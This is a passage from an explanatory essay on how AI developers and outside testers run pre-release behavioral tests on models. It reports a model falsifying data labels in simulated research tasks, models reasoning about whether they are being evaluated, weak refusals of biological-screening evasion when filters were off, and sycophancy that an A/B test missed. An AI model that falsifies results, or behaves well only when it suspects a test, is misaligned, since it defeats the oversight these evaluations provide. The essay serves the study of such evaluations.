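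Anthropic's overall assessment is also a judgment. Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic alignment risk for Claude Fable 5.1 from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, and deployed the model.

A fixed limit on the rate of bad behavior would also be flawed, because a more capable model can do more damage on the rare occasions when it misbehaves. The acceptable rate would have to fall as capability rises. *Section 4a*, an outside summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, quotes Anthropic as calling that model its best aligned so far but also the one that probably poses the greatest alignment-related risk.

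Behavioral tests can still change a model before launch. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version that rarely refused requests for help evading biological screening when its external filters were turned off. SecureBio sent OpenAI its preliminary findings on October 30. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every request in the test, and released the model on November 17. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, so users would have had some protection even without this change.

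### When a model suspects a test

A behavioral gate relies on a model acting the same way in tests as in use. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found reason to doubt this when it examined a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI reports that in one simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%). GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100 runs.

Apollo had only three days for testing, and concluded that the low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction. Across Apollo's tests, 50.6% of samples at the highest reasoning setting contained written reasoning about the possibility that Astra was under evaluation. At the next setting down, the figure was 41.1%, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5.

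Stated suspicion could not explain the whole improvement. Even if Astra suspected a test in half of the 10,000 runs and behaved well in all of those only because of the suspicion, the 17 falsifications would come from the other 5,000 runs, a rate of 0.34%, still far below 36%. Suspicion that the model doesn't write down is a harder problem, because nobody can use the written reasoning to find and exclude those runs.

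Building tests from real work can make them less recognizable. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its employees' past conversations, removed the final turn of each conversation, and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each produce a new final turn. Another model simulated the responses of the tools they used. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehavior 34 times for Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol, making Astra's count 53% lower. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of these tasks, much less often than in Apollo's tests. Among tasks where neither model mentioned such a suspicion, Astra's count was about 57% lower, so stated awareness did not account for its advantage.

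The simulation was not perfectly realistic, since the conversations it was based on had shown evaluation awareness only 0.76% of the time. The problem may also be growing. Mowshowitz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra but scored about the same on most alignment tests. Mowshowitz expects evaluations to become more misleading over time, and so takes similar scores as a sign that OpenAI is losing ground.

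However, realistic conversations are not enough to catch sycophancy. The April 2025 A/B test used real users' questions, which contained few signs of a test, but it missed the problem because it measured whether users liked the answers. A developer could replay similar conversations and have graders judge whether each answer was honest, including when the user would have preferred a different one.
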